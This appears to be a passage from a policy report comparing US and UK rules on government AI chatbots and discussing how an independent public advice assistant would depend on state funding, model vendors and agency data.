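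**United States.** The White House budget office issued two memoranda on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before using them, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. Emma gives general information, so it would ordinarily fall outside this category, even if someone loses years of progress towards citizenship because of its answer about a long trip abroad. An IRS voice bot that sets up payment plans is more likely to qualify, because it takes an action that affects the caller's debt. The memoranda don't bind the states, which run the unemployment chatbots.

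**United Kingdom.** Central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public. GOV.UK Chat therefore needs a record even though it makes no decisions. In covering such tools, the British rule is broader than the stricter duties in the EU and the United States. But it is government policy, not a statute, and publishing a record doesn't oblige a department to change anything. Publication is voluntary for police forces, so Bobbi doesn't need a record.

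### Money, models and data

An independent assistant would still depend on the state's money, a private company's model and the agency's data, and each kind of dependence could distort its answers.

State funding matters least to the assistant's independence from day to day, since states already pay for courts that rule against them and lawyers who sue them. The danger is that a government can cut the funding when the work becomes inconvenient or merely expensive. In 2013, a change in the law removed most welfare benefits cases from civil legal aid in England and Wales. The lawyers remained as independent as before, but far fewer claimants could get their help. Fixing the assistant's budget for five years would make a cut slower and more visible, though Parliament could still make one.

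A model supplier can change its terms, raise its prices or withdraw a model the assistant relies on. The second American memorandum, M-25-22, warns agencies about depending on a single vendor and encourages them to require vendors to restore the previous version if an update performs badly. The Colorado researchers avoided an outside host by running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, inside the department's own secure system. A model run this way may be less capable than the best commercial ones, but its supplier can't change the installed copy or read the conversations. An independent body could rerun the divergence test before each change, whichever model it chose.

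The assistant's dependence on the agency's data is the hardest to remove. An assistant can add tribunal decisions and welfare charities' handbooks to its sources, but only the agency knows how its officials apply a rule in practice. A law could require the agency to hand over its internal guidance and let the user send her own file to the assistant. That law would be hard to enforce if officials withheld a document that nobody outside the agency suspected existed, as Australian officials did with documents that raised legal doubts about Robodebt. An auditor who can search the agency's systems without asking first would be more likely to find it.
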